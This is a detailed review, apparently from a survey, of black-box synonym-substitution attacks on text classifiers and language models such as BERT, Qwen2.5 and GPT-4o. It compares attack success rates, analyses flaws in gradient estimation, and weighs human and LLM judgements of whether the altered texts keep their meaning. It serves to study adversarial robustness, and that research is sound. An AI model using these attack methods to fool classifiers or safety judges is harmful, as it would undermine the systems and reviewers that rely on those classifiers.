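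The table gives success rates for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning on the task.

| Victim and dataset | OASIS | HQA-Attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 44.8% | 43.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 36.8% | 32.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| DistilBERT, Yahoo | 61.2% | 55.6% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 30.6% |
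| DistilBERT, Yelp | 75.1% | 73.9% | 63.8% | 52.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5, SST-2 | 42.0% | 37.5% | 29.2% | 35.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5, AG News | 41.2% | 40.4% | 30.3% | 40.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, Yahoo | 56.5% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 46.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5, Yelp | 64.2% | 61.3% | 42.4% | 58.8% | 16.2% |

OASIS has the highest success rate in all 20 tests in the paper, but HQA-Attack alone comes within 1.5 points of it in several. LeapAttack beats TextHoaxer in 11 of the tests, including all eight on Qwen2.5, and TextHoaxer is ahead in the other 9.

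LimeAttack's results weaken the argument for starting from the original text. In the PivotAttack tests with 100 queries, LimeAttack was slightly ahead of TextHoaxer on Yelp with DistilBERT, 8.0% to 7.0%. With 1,000 queries it is far behind, 19.0% to 63.8%. TextHoaxer's successful attacks on Yelp change about five words per text. An attack that starts from the original text must find such a combination while nearly every query returns the same label. TextHoaxer starts from a text that is already misclassified and can work back toward the original. Liang and colleagues report that PivotAttack's advantage grows with the query budget, but they compared it with other attacks at larger budgets only on MR and SST-2, which have short texts, and only up to 500 queries.

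One result casts doubt on the benefit of searching for a chain. Chen and colleagues compared OASIS with a chain of the three individually strongest attacks: HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack. On Yahoo with fine-tuned Qwen2.5, this chain succeeded on 49.5% of texts, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. A chain that begins with HQA-Attack and gives it the whole budget should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, apart from random variation, so one figure is probably wrong or comes from different settings.

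### Language models as victims

PivotAttack's tests include two small language models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. In the zero-shot tests, the models label text from a prompt, without training on the task. The table gives accuracy before the attack, then success rates with 100 queries.

| Victim and dataset | Accuracy | PivotAttack | LeapAttack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
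| Gemma 3 zero-shot, MR | 71.5% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 zero-shot, Yelp | 81.7% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, MR | 79.7% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, Yelp | 89.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, MR | 97.0% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yelp | 98.3% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 much harder to attack. The attacks differ little on the fine-tuned model, and PivotAttack leads LeapAttack on Yelp by about five reviews in a thousand. On Amazon with zero-shot Qwen2.5, PivotAttack scores 21.8%, below LimeAttack's 23.7% and TextHacker's 22.8%.

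On Yahoo, every attack succeeded on more than 80% of texts against both zero-shot models, but these models were poor classifiers even before the attacks, with accuracies of 19.6% and 23.7% across ten topics. The attacks could therefore target only the minority of texts that the models had labeled correctly, some of them probably by luck.

*LBA* uses larger victim models. Two are open models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, and the third is a hosted OpenAI model. This model is listed as GPT-4o in the tables but as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", a text-to-speech model, in the description of the setup, so it's unclear which model the attacks targeted.

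With 50 queries, the attacks fooled this victim on 71.7% of MR sentences. LBA changed 19.8% of the words, TextHoaxer 32.6% and LeapAttack 33.2%. On Yelp, with 200 queries, the success rate was 50.7%, and LBA changed 22.3% of the words. All of these percentages of changed words are well above the 10% limit in the OASIS tests.

Earlier tests on hosted models were smaller. With 100 queries and the 10% limit, LimeAttack succeeded on 61% of 100 MR sentences against GPT-3 and 25% against gpt-3.5-turbo. Yu and colleagues attacked Amazon's sentiment service with 20 IMDB reviews. TextHoaxer changed the label of 13 reviews, and TextHacker changed the label of 15. The PivotAttack, LBA and OASIS experiments included no victim model released in 2026, so their results don't show how current flagship models would respond.

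### Baselines that disagree

The scores for older attacks vary so much between papers that small leads mean little. The most obvious conflict is on Yahoo with zero-shot Qwen2.5, where TextHoaxer succeeded on 91.3% of texts with 100 queries in the PivotAttack paper, but on only 15.6% with 1,000 queries in the OASIS paper. LeapAttack's success rate was 92.8% in the first paper and 33.6% in the second. OASIS sets a minimum similarity, which could explain some of the difference, but in the one test where Liang and colleagues report similarity, on Yelp with BERT, every attack they list had a similarity score above 99%. A different prompt could also explain some of the difference.

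The PivotAttack and LimeAttack papers also report different results for the same attacks, although both used 100 queries. Against BERT on MR, *LimeAttack* reports 27.0% for TextHoaxer and 26.5% for LeapAttack, about 10 and 11 points lower than in the PivotAttack paper.

On the inference datasets, the difference is large enough to change the ranking. In the *LimeAttack* tests, LeapAttack succeeded on 28.3% of SNLI texts, 49.1% of MNLI and 56.0% of mMNLI. The PivotAttack paper reports lower rates for PivotAttack, at 25.8%, 47.7% and 54.8%. The BERT victims had almost the same accuracy before the attacks, so a different victim is unlikely to explain the difference.

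Similarity scores are also hard to compare. TextHoaxer's own paper reports 84.7% similarity on IMDB with 5.2% of the words changed, while the LBA paper reports 94.5% with 8.8% changed. Changing more words should normally lower similarity, so the two papers probably calculated it differently, even though both name the Universal Sentence Encoder.

All of these comparisons come from researchers presenting their own attack. That includes OASIS, because Chen and colleagues are promoting their chain even though it consists of other people's attacks. Two of these three researchers also worked on PivotAttack, which they left out of both the chain and the comparison.

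## Why directions in embedding space fit discrete text imperfectly

PivotAttack and LBA don't use an estimated direction, and HQA-Attack lost only a few points of similarity when Liu and colleagues replaced its direction and transition word with random synonyms. In image attacks like HopSkipJumpAttack, the whole search depends on the estimated direction. Part of the difference arises because no text lies halfway between two words, no replacement is arbitrarily small, and every direction has to end in a real word. Every text attack faces these obstacles, but even without them the estimate would be poor, because of where synonyms lie among the word vectors and because the victim model represents them so differently.

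### What each attack approximates

| Attack | What it approximates | In which space | From what signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoAttack | The nearest point on the decision boundary | The victim's vectors for whole texts | The victim's parameters and gradients |
| TextHoaxer | The slope of the similarity score | The attacker's word vectors, all positions at once | The similarity scores of two texts |
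| LeapAttack | The slope of Q, the victim's score for the wrong label minus its score for the correct one | The attacker's word vectors, one position at a time | The labels of five texts |
| HQA-Attack | The slope of the similarity score | The attacker's word vectors, one position at a time | The similarity scores of six texts |

Only GeoAttack and LeapAttack estimate any property of the boundary, and only GeoAttack does so in the victim model's own vector space. TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack use labels to reject texts.

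In an appendix to *HQA-Attack*, Liu and colleagues say that the step that raises similarity also moves the text closer to the boundary. This is at best a tendency, because a text can be very similar to the original and still lie well beyond the boundary. When Meng and Wattenhofer replaced "killer" with "slayer" in a news item, the meaning hardly changed, but the text moved from 1.59 on the correct side of the boundary to 1.60 on the wrong side, and the probability of the correct label fell from 98.20% to 1.60%.

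### Unevenly placed synonyms

HopSkipJumpAttack sends its probes evenly in all directions. LeapAttack can only probe with synonyms, whose embeddings differ more in some directions than in others, and this biases its gradient estimate.

The simplest case is a flat boundary with the current text on it. Let w be the boundary's normal, the vector at right angles to it that points into the wrong class. A probe u gets a wrong label (μ = +1) if w · u is positive, and the correct label (μ = −1) otherwise. The probes come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, a matrix that describes how widely they vary in each direction. A substitution in *High-Dimensional Estimation of Structured Signals from Non-Linear Observations* (2016), a statistics paper, makes it easy to find where the average of μu points:

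1. Write each probe as u = √C z, where z varies equally in all directions. The label then depends on the sign of (√C w) · z.
2. Since z favours no direction, the average of μz points along √C w.
3. Multiplying by √C turns z back into u, so the average of μu points along √C √C w = Cw.

The estimate therefore points along Cw instead of w. For example, if w = (1, 1) and C = diag(4, 1), the probes vary twice as widely horizontally as vertically. Then Cw = (4, 1), which is at 14 degrees to the horizontal, while w is at 45 degrees. The estimate is about 31 degrees off, and more probes won't reduce this error because the average itself points along Cw.

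An error of this size can change which word the attacker picks. Suppose one synonym would move the text by (2, 0) and another by (1, 2). The second moves it further into the wrong class (w · u = 3, against 2 for the first), but LeapAttack's rule would choose the first because it has the higher cosine with (4, 1), 0.97 against 0.65.

HQA-Attack weights each difference vector by the gain in similarity, so its direction is also biased towards wherever the sampled synonyms vary most. TextHoaxer avoids this bias by drawing its noise evenly, but it then has to round to the nearest synonym.

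For images, C is the same in every direction, so Cw and w are parallel. Chen and colleagues also give a limit on the error for curved boundaries. The cosine between their average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇Q‖²),

where d is the number of dimensions, δ is the length of a probe, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. In 300 dimensions, this guarantees a cosine of 0.9 only if the gradient changes by no more than about 0.1% of its length over the length of one probe. An image attacker can shorten the probes until this is true. Two word vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7, the cutoff in TextFooler, are 0.77 apart, and the attacker can't bring them closer. So the guarantee fails for synonyms twice over, since they are neither evenly placed nor close enough.

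A standard correction for the uneven spread is to multiply the estimate by C⁻¹. *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* (2014) points out that this removes the bias. In the example, it turns (4, 1) back into (1, 1). However, the correction can increase the error. *Linear signal recovery from b-bit-quantized linear measurements* (2016) proves an error bound for the corrected estimate that grows with the ratio between the widest and the narrowest spread of the probes. An attacker knows the vectors of all the synonyms and could compute C without any queries, but neither LeapAttack nor HQA-Attack applies this correction.

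However, the correction would make the estimated direction useless for ranking untested synonyms. A set of 50 words spans at most 49 of the 300 dimensions, so C has no inverse, and the attacker would have to apply the correction within those 49. If the words span all 49, the correction places every word at the same distance from every other. An untested synonym is then no closer to the words that worked than to the words that failed, and its projection on the estimated direction is exactly zero. Five labels carry information about untested synonyms only because the words are unevenly spread, which also biases LeapAttack's estimate.

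An uneven spread can be an advantage. *GeoDA* (2020) presents an image attack that treats the boundary as locally flat, and shows that an attacker with prior information can skew the probes deliberately to estimate the normal more accurately. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of image attacks, GeoDA draws its probes from a Gaussian distribution with a covariance matrix, as in the example above. If w were (1, 0) in that example, Cw would be (4, 0), which points in the same direction, so the estimate would have no bias. An uneven spread of synonyms would help in this way if the victim were most sensitive to the same differences that separate the synonyms in the attacker's vectors. This is possible, but counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to match dictionaries and takes no account of any victim.

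### Five samples in 300 dimensions

LeapAttack's estimate is a weighted sum of five difference vectors whose weights add up to zero, so it lies in a space of only four dimensions. In the other 296 dimensions, the estimate is zero whatever the true gradient is. Five labels also allow only 30 different estimates, one for each mixture of right and wrong answers.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give a formula for how accurate such estimates are. Their image attack is a version of HopSkipJumpAttack for classifiers with random errors in their answers, and it uses the formula to decide how many probes to send. For n evenly distributed probes in d dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

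1 / √(1 + (d − 1) / (nα²)).

α is √(2/π), or about 0.80, when the probes are centred on the boundary and the labels have no errors. The table gives the formula's results for the 300 dimensions of the word vectors and for the 49 that a synonym set can span.

| Probes | Cosine in 300 dimensions | Cosine in 49 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

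With five probes in 300 dimensions, the estimated gradient is about 84 degrees from the true one. Getting within 45 degrees would take about 470 probes for a single word, almost half of a 1,000-query budget.

Image attacks can succeed with less accurate gradient estimates. *QEBA* (2020) puts the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients at only about 0.02 for 100 probes on an image of 150,528 numbers. Drawing the probes from a smaller space that contains much of the gradient raises it to about 0.06, enough to make the attack noticeably more efficient. A direction 84 degrees from the gradient still leads slightly uphill, so a short enough step along it makes some progress. An image attacker can take many such steps, whereas a text attacker has to replace a whole word each time.

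The second column of cosines is the fairer one for LeapAttack because the part of the gradient outside those 49 dimensions has no effect on any permitted replacement, so the attack doesn't need to estimate it. If the synonyms vary mainly in a few directions, the effective number of dimensions is even lower and the estimate is better, but it is also more biased towards those directions.

In either column, going from three probes to ten raises the expected cosine by roughly three-quarters. But when Ye and colleagues made this change in LeapAttack, the resulting texts were no better. The bias may be the larger error, in which case extra samples would probably not help much.

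### The attacker's map and the victim's

The calculations so far assume that the victim's score changes smoothly across the attacker's word vectors. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption explicitly for its own attack, which requires a smooth transformation from the attacker's vectors to the victim's internal ones.

If it does, the attacker doesn't need to know the transformation, because the labels already include its effect and Q has a definite slope in the attacker's space. The attack depends on synonyms that are close together in the attacker's vectors having similar effects on the victim.

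A direction in the counter-fitted embedding space may not correspond to a consistent direction in the classifier's own representation. WordCNN and WordLSTM start from GloVe vectors, where words have different neighbours than in the counter-fitted space. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so it may receive one of two neighbouring synonyms as a single unit and the other as three. It also represents a word differently in each sentence. In effect, the transformation from the counter-fitted space to the classifier's representation changes from text to text, so an attacker can't learn it once and reuse it.

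"Slayer" shows how far a near-synonym can move a text inside a victim model. The same changes in the attacker's vectors can also lead to different classes in different models. In an example from the appendix to *HQA-Attack*, a news item about a drug trial has "kingpin" replaced with "punisher" in one place and "studs" in the other. BERT labelled the altered text as sports, WordCNN as world news and WordLSTM as business.

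Treating these irregular effects as label errors, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula allows for, gives one estimate of the damage. If 20% of the labels contradict the flat boundary, the expected cosine for five probes falls from 0.10 to 0.06 in 300 dimensions, and from 0.25 to 0.15 in 49. This estimate is too optimistic in one respect. Repeating a query and averaging the answers can reduce random errors, but it doesn't help against an ordinary victim classifier, which gives the same text the same label every time.

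Still, the attacker's vectors contain some information about the victim. Berger and colleagues attacked BERT with three rules, which replace each word with the closest, a random or the farthest of its 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. Without any restrictions on meaning, the respective success rates were 55.5%, 68.3% and 78.3% on MR, and 58.0%, 70.0% and 81.0% on SNLI. Words farther away in the attacker's vectors were therefore more likely to change the label. Some of these label changes may be correct, though, because the replacements can change the text's meaning. The result also concerns distance, which LeapAttack's cosine rule ignores, so it doesn't show that directions carry over to the victim.

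### Words that act together

LeapAttack estimates a direction for each position while it holds the other words fixed, then changes several positions together. This can go wrong when the effect of one word depends on another.

Suppose a text has two words that the attacker can replace. Let a be 0 if the first word is the original and 2 if it is the synonym, and define b the same way for the second word. The table gives Q for two hypothetical victim classifiers, where a positive value means the classifier mislabels the text.

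| Words replaced | Q = a + b − 3 | Q = ab − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −1 |
| First only | −1 | −1 |
| Second only | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 3 |

Both victim models change their label only when the two replacements are made together. A hard-label attacker who starts from the original text and tests one word at a time gets the correct label every time, and so can't tell which replacements would help.

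The two victims differ for an attacker with soft-label or white-box access. The first adds the effects of the words, so the attacker can see that each replacement helps. In the second, the slope with respect to a is b, and the slope with respect to b is a. Both slopes are zero at the original text, so even the exact gradient doesn't show that replacing both words would work.

With the second victim, changing one word can also reverse the slope for another. If some other synonym put b at −2, the slope for the first word would be −2 instead of 2. A direction that LeapAttack had estimated for the first word before changing the second would point the wrong way.

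Starting from an adversarial text solves the problem in the table. With both words replaced, restoring either one brings back the correct label, so the attacker can tell that both matter. This is another benefit of random initialisation, but only for the combinations it happens to find.

Testing words jointly would be more reliable, but the number of queries grows quickly. With eight changed positions and five synonyms for each, testing one word at a time takes 40 queries, while testing every pair of positions takes 28 × 25 = 700. *LBA* argues more generally that existing attacks settle one position after another and so miss good combinations, although checking all combinations is impractical. LBA's own weights also count successes for single positions, so they can't represent a pair that works only together. But as the paper describes the search, LBA continues from an accepted text even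 if the classifier still labels it correctly. It can therefore reach a better text through one that fails, which LeapAttack's updates aren't designed to do.

Interactions between word changes probably matter less in short texts, where attacks often change only one word. *Don't Search for a Search Method* includes only one relevant comparison, on short texts with strict limits on which words may replace which. Particle swarm optimisation, a search that can revise combinations of positions, succeeded on 22.0% of MR sentences. A method that goes through the words once in a fixed order succeeded on 17.8%, with about one-eightieth as many queries. On SNLI, the success rates were 20.0% for the swarm and 19.6% for the fixed-order method.

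### Ranking fifty words better than chance

Despite these problems, one could argue that a rough estimate of the direction is good enough if it ranks a few dozen synonyms somewhat better than chance. The attack repeats this step many times, so small gains can add up.

Finding a direction takes queries that the attacker could use for more random tries, so a direction that is better than chance can still be less effective than random choice. Suppose 10% of the synonyms at a position are good choices, and a direction doubles the chance of picking one to 20%. With 70 queries, LeapAttack can make 10 choices at seven queries each, with an 89% chance that at least one is good. The version with random synonyms needs only two queries per choice, so it can make 35, with a 97% chance. To match that, the direction would have to roughly triple the chance of a good choice, to about 31%. These figures are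 approximate because the choices aren't quite independent.

LeapAttack can also estimate a direction only if at least one of the five synonyms it tests leaves the label wrong, because five identical results give a zero vector. By then the attacker has already found a synonym that works, so the direction is useful only if it leads to a better one.

Berger and colleagues encountered this problem with DiscreteZOO, their attack that adapts gradient estimation from images to text. DiscreteZOO ranks the words of a text by importance, then samples real words near the top-ranked one in embedding space and measures how much each changes the victim's score. It divides each change by the distance to that neighbour, averages the resulting directions, and moves to the word that best fits the average. The sampled neighbours often included one that already flipped the label, so Berger and colleagues made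 the attack accept such a word without calculating a direction.

Because DiscreteZOO has access to the victim's probabilities, it should get better directions than LeapAttack. For attacks on BERT without restrictions on meaning, each cell of the table gives the success rate, the average number of queries and the share of words changed.

| Method | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| DiscreteZOO | 97.9%, 119, 17.8% | 98.1%, 58, 6.8% |
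| Same word order, testing every neighbour | 99.6%, 154, 16.6% | 100.0%, 85, 6.5% |
| Random words, repeated until the label flips | 98.7%, 16, 37.5% | 99.9%, 7, 16.3% |

DiscreteZOO used 23% fewer queries than testing every neighbour on MR and 31% fewer on SNLI, but its success rate was about two points lower. Some of the reduction must come from stopping early rather than from the direction. Random replacement needed far fewer queries than either method but changed more than twice as many words.

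Under strict limits, which require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one, the average word had only 0.72 permitted neighbours, so there was hardly anything to rank. Repeated runs of DiscreteZOO on MR gave identical success rates, probably because it sampled every permitted word. Berger and colleagues conclude that approximate gradients help slightly, and only when there are many words to choose from. Sets of 50 synonyms are closer to that case, so these results don't rule out a benefit for LeapAttack.

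However, they measured how often attacks succeed, not whether the estimated directions were right. No published study of text attacks seems to compare estimated directions with the victim's true gradient, or with the labels of synonyms that the attacker hasn't tested. *LeapAttack* and *HQA-Attack* contain only indirect evidence, from the quality of the final texts.

With a copy of WordCNN, a researcher could find the true value of Q for every synonym at one position in only 50 runs of the model, then check whether LeapAttack's cosines put the untested synonyms in roughly the right order. As a control, the researcher could shuffle the five labels before calculating the direction. This would remove the information about which synonyms worked while keeping the number of queries and the rule for skipping words the same. If shuffled labels led to texts of nearly the same quality, the gains in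 the LeapAttack ablation would have to come from its choice of which words to change rather than from the geometry.

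## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A changed label is a mistake by the classifier only if the original label is still right for the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MR where it probably isn't. A critic wrote that the makers of a film "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler replaced "riveting", "romantic" and "ride" with "baffling", "sappy" and "motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the altered text negative.

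The perturbation rate can't rule this out, because it only counts changed words. Changing only "riveting" to "boring" in that 13-word sentence would give a rate of under 8%. The similarity score is meant to measure meaning, but a word change can alter the meaning of a text without altering its correct label, or the reverse. Replacing "fraction" with "percentage" in the Yahoo question changed the answer but not the topic, which is the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the correct label.

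### What readers made of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would give. To test this, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes to a text preserved its meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older genetic attack averaged 2.70. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

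Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and no new errors according to LanguageTool. The average rating rose to about 4 ("agree"), but the success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop on MR, where the success rate without it was 52.9%.

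Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), a team that includes both inventors of GeoAttack, tested single replacements in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked crowd workers whether each replacement, shown with a few words of context, preserved the meaning. Only 24 of TextFooler's 100 replacements and 13 of PWWS's averaged above "somewhat agree".

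Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it passed. If 24% of replacements pass, a text with three replacements has a 0.24³ = 1.4% chance of being valid. Across texts with any number of replacements, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1% of BAE's. The calculation assumes that replacements pass or fail independently. If good replacements tend to occur together, the true share is higher, though they expect it to be lower.

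In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether people still give altered texts their original label. They had 378 people read short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. The readers marked each review as positive or negative, and also marked whether a computer had altered it.

| Texts | Source of new words | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
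|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Nearly all of TextFooler's texts failed Hauser and colleagues' test of meaning, yet readers gave them the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered texts. Both results can hold because a reader can object to a replacement and still see that a review is positive. Whether a classifier made a mistake depends on the label, so TextFooler's results hold up better than the title *BERT is Robust!* suggests. BAE's don't, because readers guessing at random would have matched the original label half the time.

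Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers kept the original label, but more changes made a text less clear and more suspicious. The perturbation rate therefore seems to be a better measure of how natural a text looks than of whether its label is still right.

### Neighbours that are not synonyms

None of these three studies included TextHoaxer or LeapAttack, but TextFooler is a close substitute because it takes its words from the same counter-fitted vectors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined what those vectors offer. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News, they took the 30 nearest neighbours and sorted them with WordNet. On average, the 30 words contained

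- 0.22 synonyms in the sense that the sentence needed;
- 1.01 synonyms in some other sense;
- 1.55 other forms of the same word, such as a plural or a past tense;
- 27.22 words that were none of these.

The count is probably too harsh, because a word like "group" can replace "team" in many sentences without being its synonym. But the list for "team", in a story about a private space race, also includes "appliance", "computers" and the Spanish "grupo". For "sets", as in setting a launch date, it includes "gambling" and the French "jeux". A part-of-speech filter might remove "gambling", but it would keep "appliance". LeapAttack makes the same kind of error when it replaces "day" with "jours". Each word has a single vector for all its senses, so the neighbours of one sense can appear as replacements for another.

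WordNet lists synonyms by sense, but PWWS chooses among them without regard to sense. For example, "I highly recommend it" could become "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News, about 20% were given a synonym for the right sense and 75% a synonym for the wrong sense. GeoAttack also takes its replacement words from WordNet, so it would have the same problem unless it checks the sense.

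A stricter limit on word similarity doesn't solve this. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, as expected after counter-fitting, but 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. The last figure is below chance because another form of a word, such as "marketed" for "market", is usually closer to it than a true synonym is. Raising the limit therefore favours wrong inflections. For example, Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

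LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee put an average of more than four into each test sentence, it reported about one error per sentence. It found no new grammatical errors in the strict attack's texts, but it may have missed some.

Sentence encoders are no better at detecting a bad replacement. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Antonym replacements scored about as high as synonym replacements. The counter-fitted neighbours contained no antonyms, so an outright reversal such as "cheap" for "expensive" should be rare in TextHoaxer and its successors. A near-reversal can still occur, as when "baffling" replaced "riveting".

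Hauser and colleagues found that replacements with higher word or sentence similarity were more likely to satisfy human readers. But a similarity score that separates good replacements from bad ones on average can still be a poor guide when an attack uses it to choose among close candidates.

### Scoring an attack by what it optimises

Suppose a critic wrote "I can't compare this film to the first two", and replacing "compare" with either "liken" or "compares" would fool the classifier. In this invented example, the version with "liken" has a similarity of 0.95 and the version with "compares" has 0.97. Both change one word, so the perturbation rate is the same. An attack that maximises similarity will choose "compares", which raises its average score but makes the sentence worse. The gap of 0.02, or two points, is a typical lead in this literature, such as LeapAttack's over HLBB. The mistake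 is also common, as Morris and colleagues counted 328 errors of this type in about 3,100 altered texts, compared with 25 in the originals.

TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack both search for texts that the Universal Sentence Encoder scores highly, and the papers that introduced them rank the attacks by the same score. This search finds texts that are close in meaning, but also texts whose similarity the encoder overestimates. A more thorough search can find more of the latter. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) evaluates similarity measures by attacking them directly, because an altered text may succeed by fooling the similarity model.

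*LBA* has the same problem, because its main tables compare attacks on the same four measures it uses to choose texts. But the paper also includes two checks that no attack optimised for. In one, GPT-4o labelled the texts each attack produced against BERT with the smallest query budget. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the correct original label.

| Dataset | Original texts | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
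|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 82.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 91.9% |

On MR, LBA clearly beat TextHoaxer on similarity and perturbation rate, but GPT-4o gave the altered texts their original label equally often for both attacks. On AG News, a similar lead in similarity did come with more texts keeping their label. A gain in similarity is therefore a poor predictor of how many more texts keep their label. Readers also ranked TextHoaxer and HLBB equally, despite TextHoaxer's higher scores.

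In the other check, ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each attack on MR and IMDB, this time with the middle budget. On MR they gave the original label 66.0% of the time for TextHoaxer, 67.5% for LeapAttack, 65.2% for HQA-Attack and 70.4% for LBA. On IMDB the figures were between 86.9% and 90.6%, probably because a long review has many other words that show the reviewer's opinion. On MR, HQA-Attack had a higher similarity score than LeapAttack, but the volunteers gave the original label less often for its texts. The reverse was true on IMDB. With only 50 texts, differences this small could be due to chance.

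The loss on MR is too large to dismiss that way. With this budget, the attacks changed BERT's label on 93.6% of the sentences. If readers still give TextHoaxer's texts the original label 66% of the time, only about 62% of the attacked sentences are clear mistakes by BERT. This figure is rough because readers also mislabel some unaltered reviews, and the paper doesn't report how many.

### Language models as judges

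GPT-4o is a convenient judge, but synonym attacks may fool it too. *LBA* also uses it as a victim model, and the attacks succeeded on most MR sentences. When GPT-4o gives an altered review a new label, either the sentiment has changed or GPT-4o has made the same kind of mistake as BERT. The volunteers' figures on MR were close to GPT-4o's, which is reassuring, although the two checks used different budgets.

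Evidence from another kind of attack is less encouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language models' judgements of whether a chatbot's answer is harmful with those of human labellers. When the answers came from adversarial attacks, the models did only slightly better than chance on average, and they overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the models' training data. Synonym attacks also distort text, but labelling a film review is easier than judging harm, so the result may not apply to them.

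A better practice is to have people check a sample of the model's judgments. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), on attacks against detectors of AI-written text, reports GPT-4o ratings of 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5 for preserved meaning. It also uses three human annotators for 300 pairs of texts, and reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic. However, a rewrite can stay on topic without keeping the original meaning.

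*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures, but human evaluators judged that only 7% of its texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. BeamAttack takes its words from a language model and also deletes words, so this result is closer to BAE's than to TextHoaxer's.

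Changes may be harder to notice in longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers of academic papers had difficulty finding synonym replacements even when they knew the text had been altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers were good at spotting changes, but they saw at most 50 words at a time.

### What an unnatural text can still reveal

Even a clumsy text arguably reveals what a classifier relies on, and Hauser and colleagues' word counts support this. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times in BERT's training data, and their replacements only 18 times. About 67% of the removed words had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with 25% of the replacements. BERT seems to fail partly because the new words were rare in its training data and partly because it associates them with other topics.

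This knowledge helps make classifiers more robust. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with random counter-fitted neighbours swapped in, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed.

An altered text can reveal a weakness in the classifier as long as readers can still tell which label is right. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned BERT's label from negative to positive, which is a mistake even if the new sentence is awkward. If the altered text is nonsense, no label is right, and the attack shows only which words the classifier responds to.

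The reply can also justify using unnatural texts for adversarial training. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts visibly faulty examples only for this purpose. But such texts don't always help, and training on the "sappy motorbike" teaches the model that this phrase is praise. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's texts to the training data for MR, BERT became slightly less accurate and no more robust. Meng and colleagues, however, got large gains from examples generated afresh during training.

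Whether noticeable changes matter for security depends on who reads the text after the classifier. Fake news or a phishing email has to convince a person, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, so an attack that most readers notice is a weak threat. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share pirated documents, who don't mind obvious alterations if the content survives.

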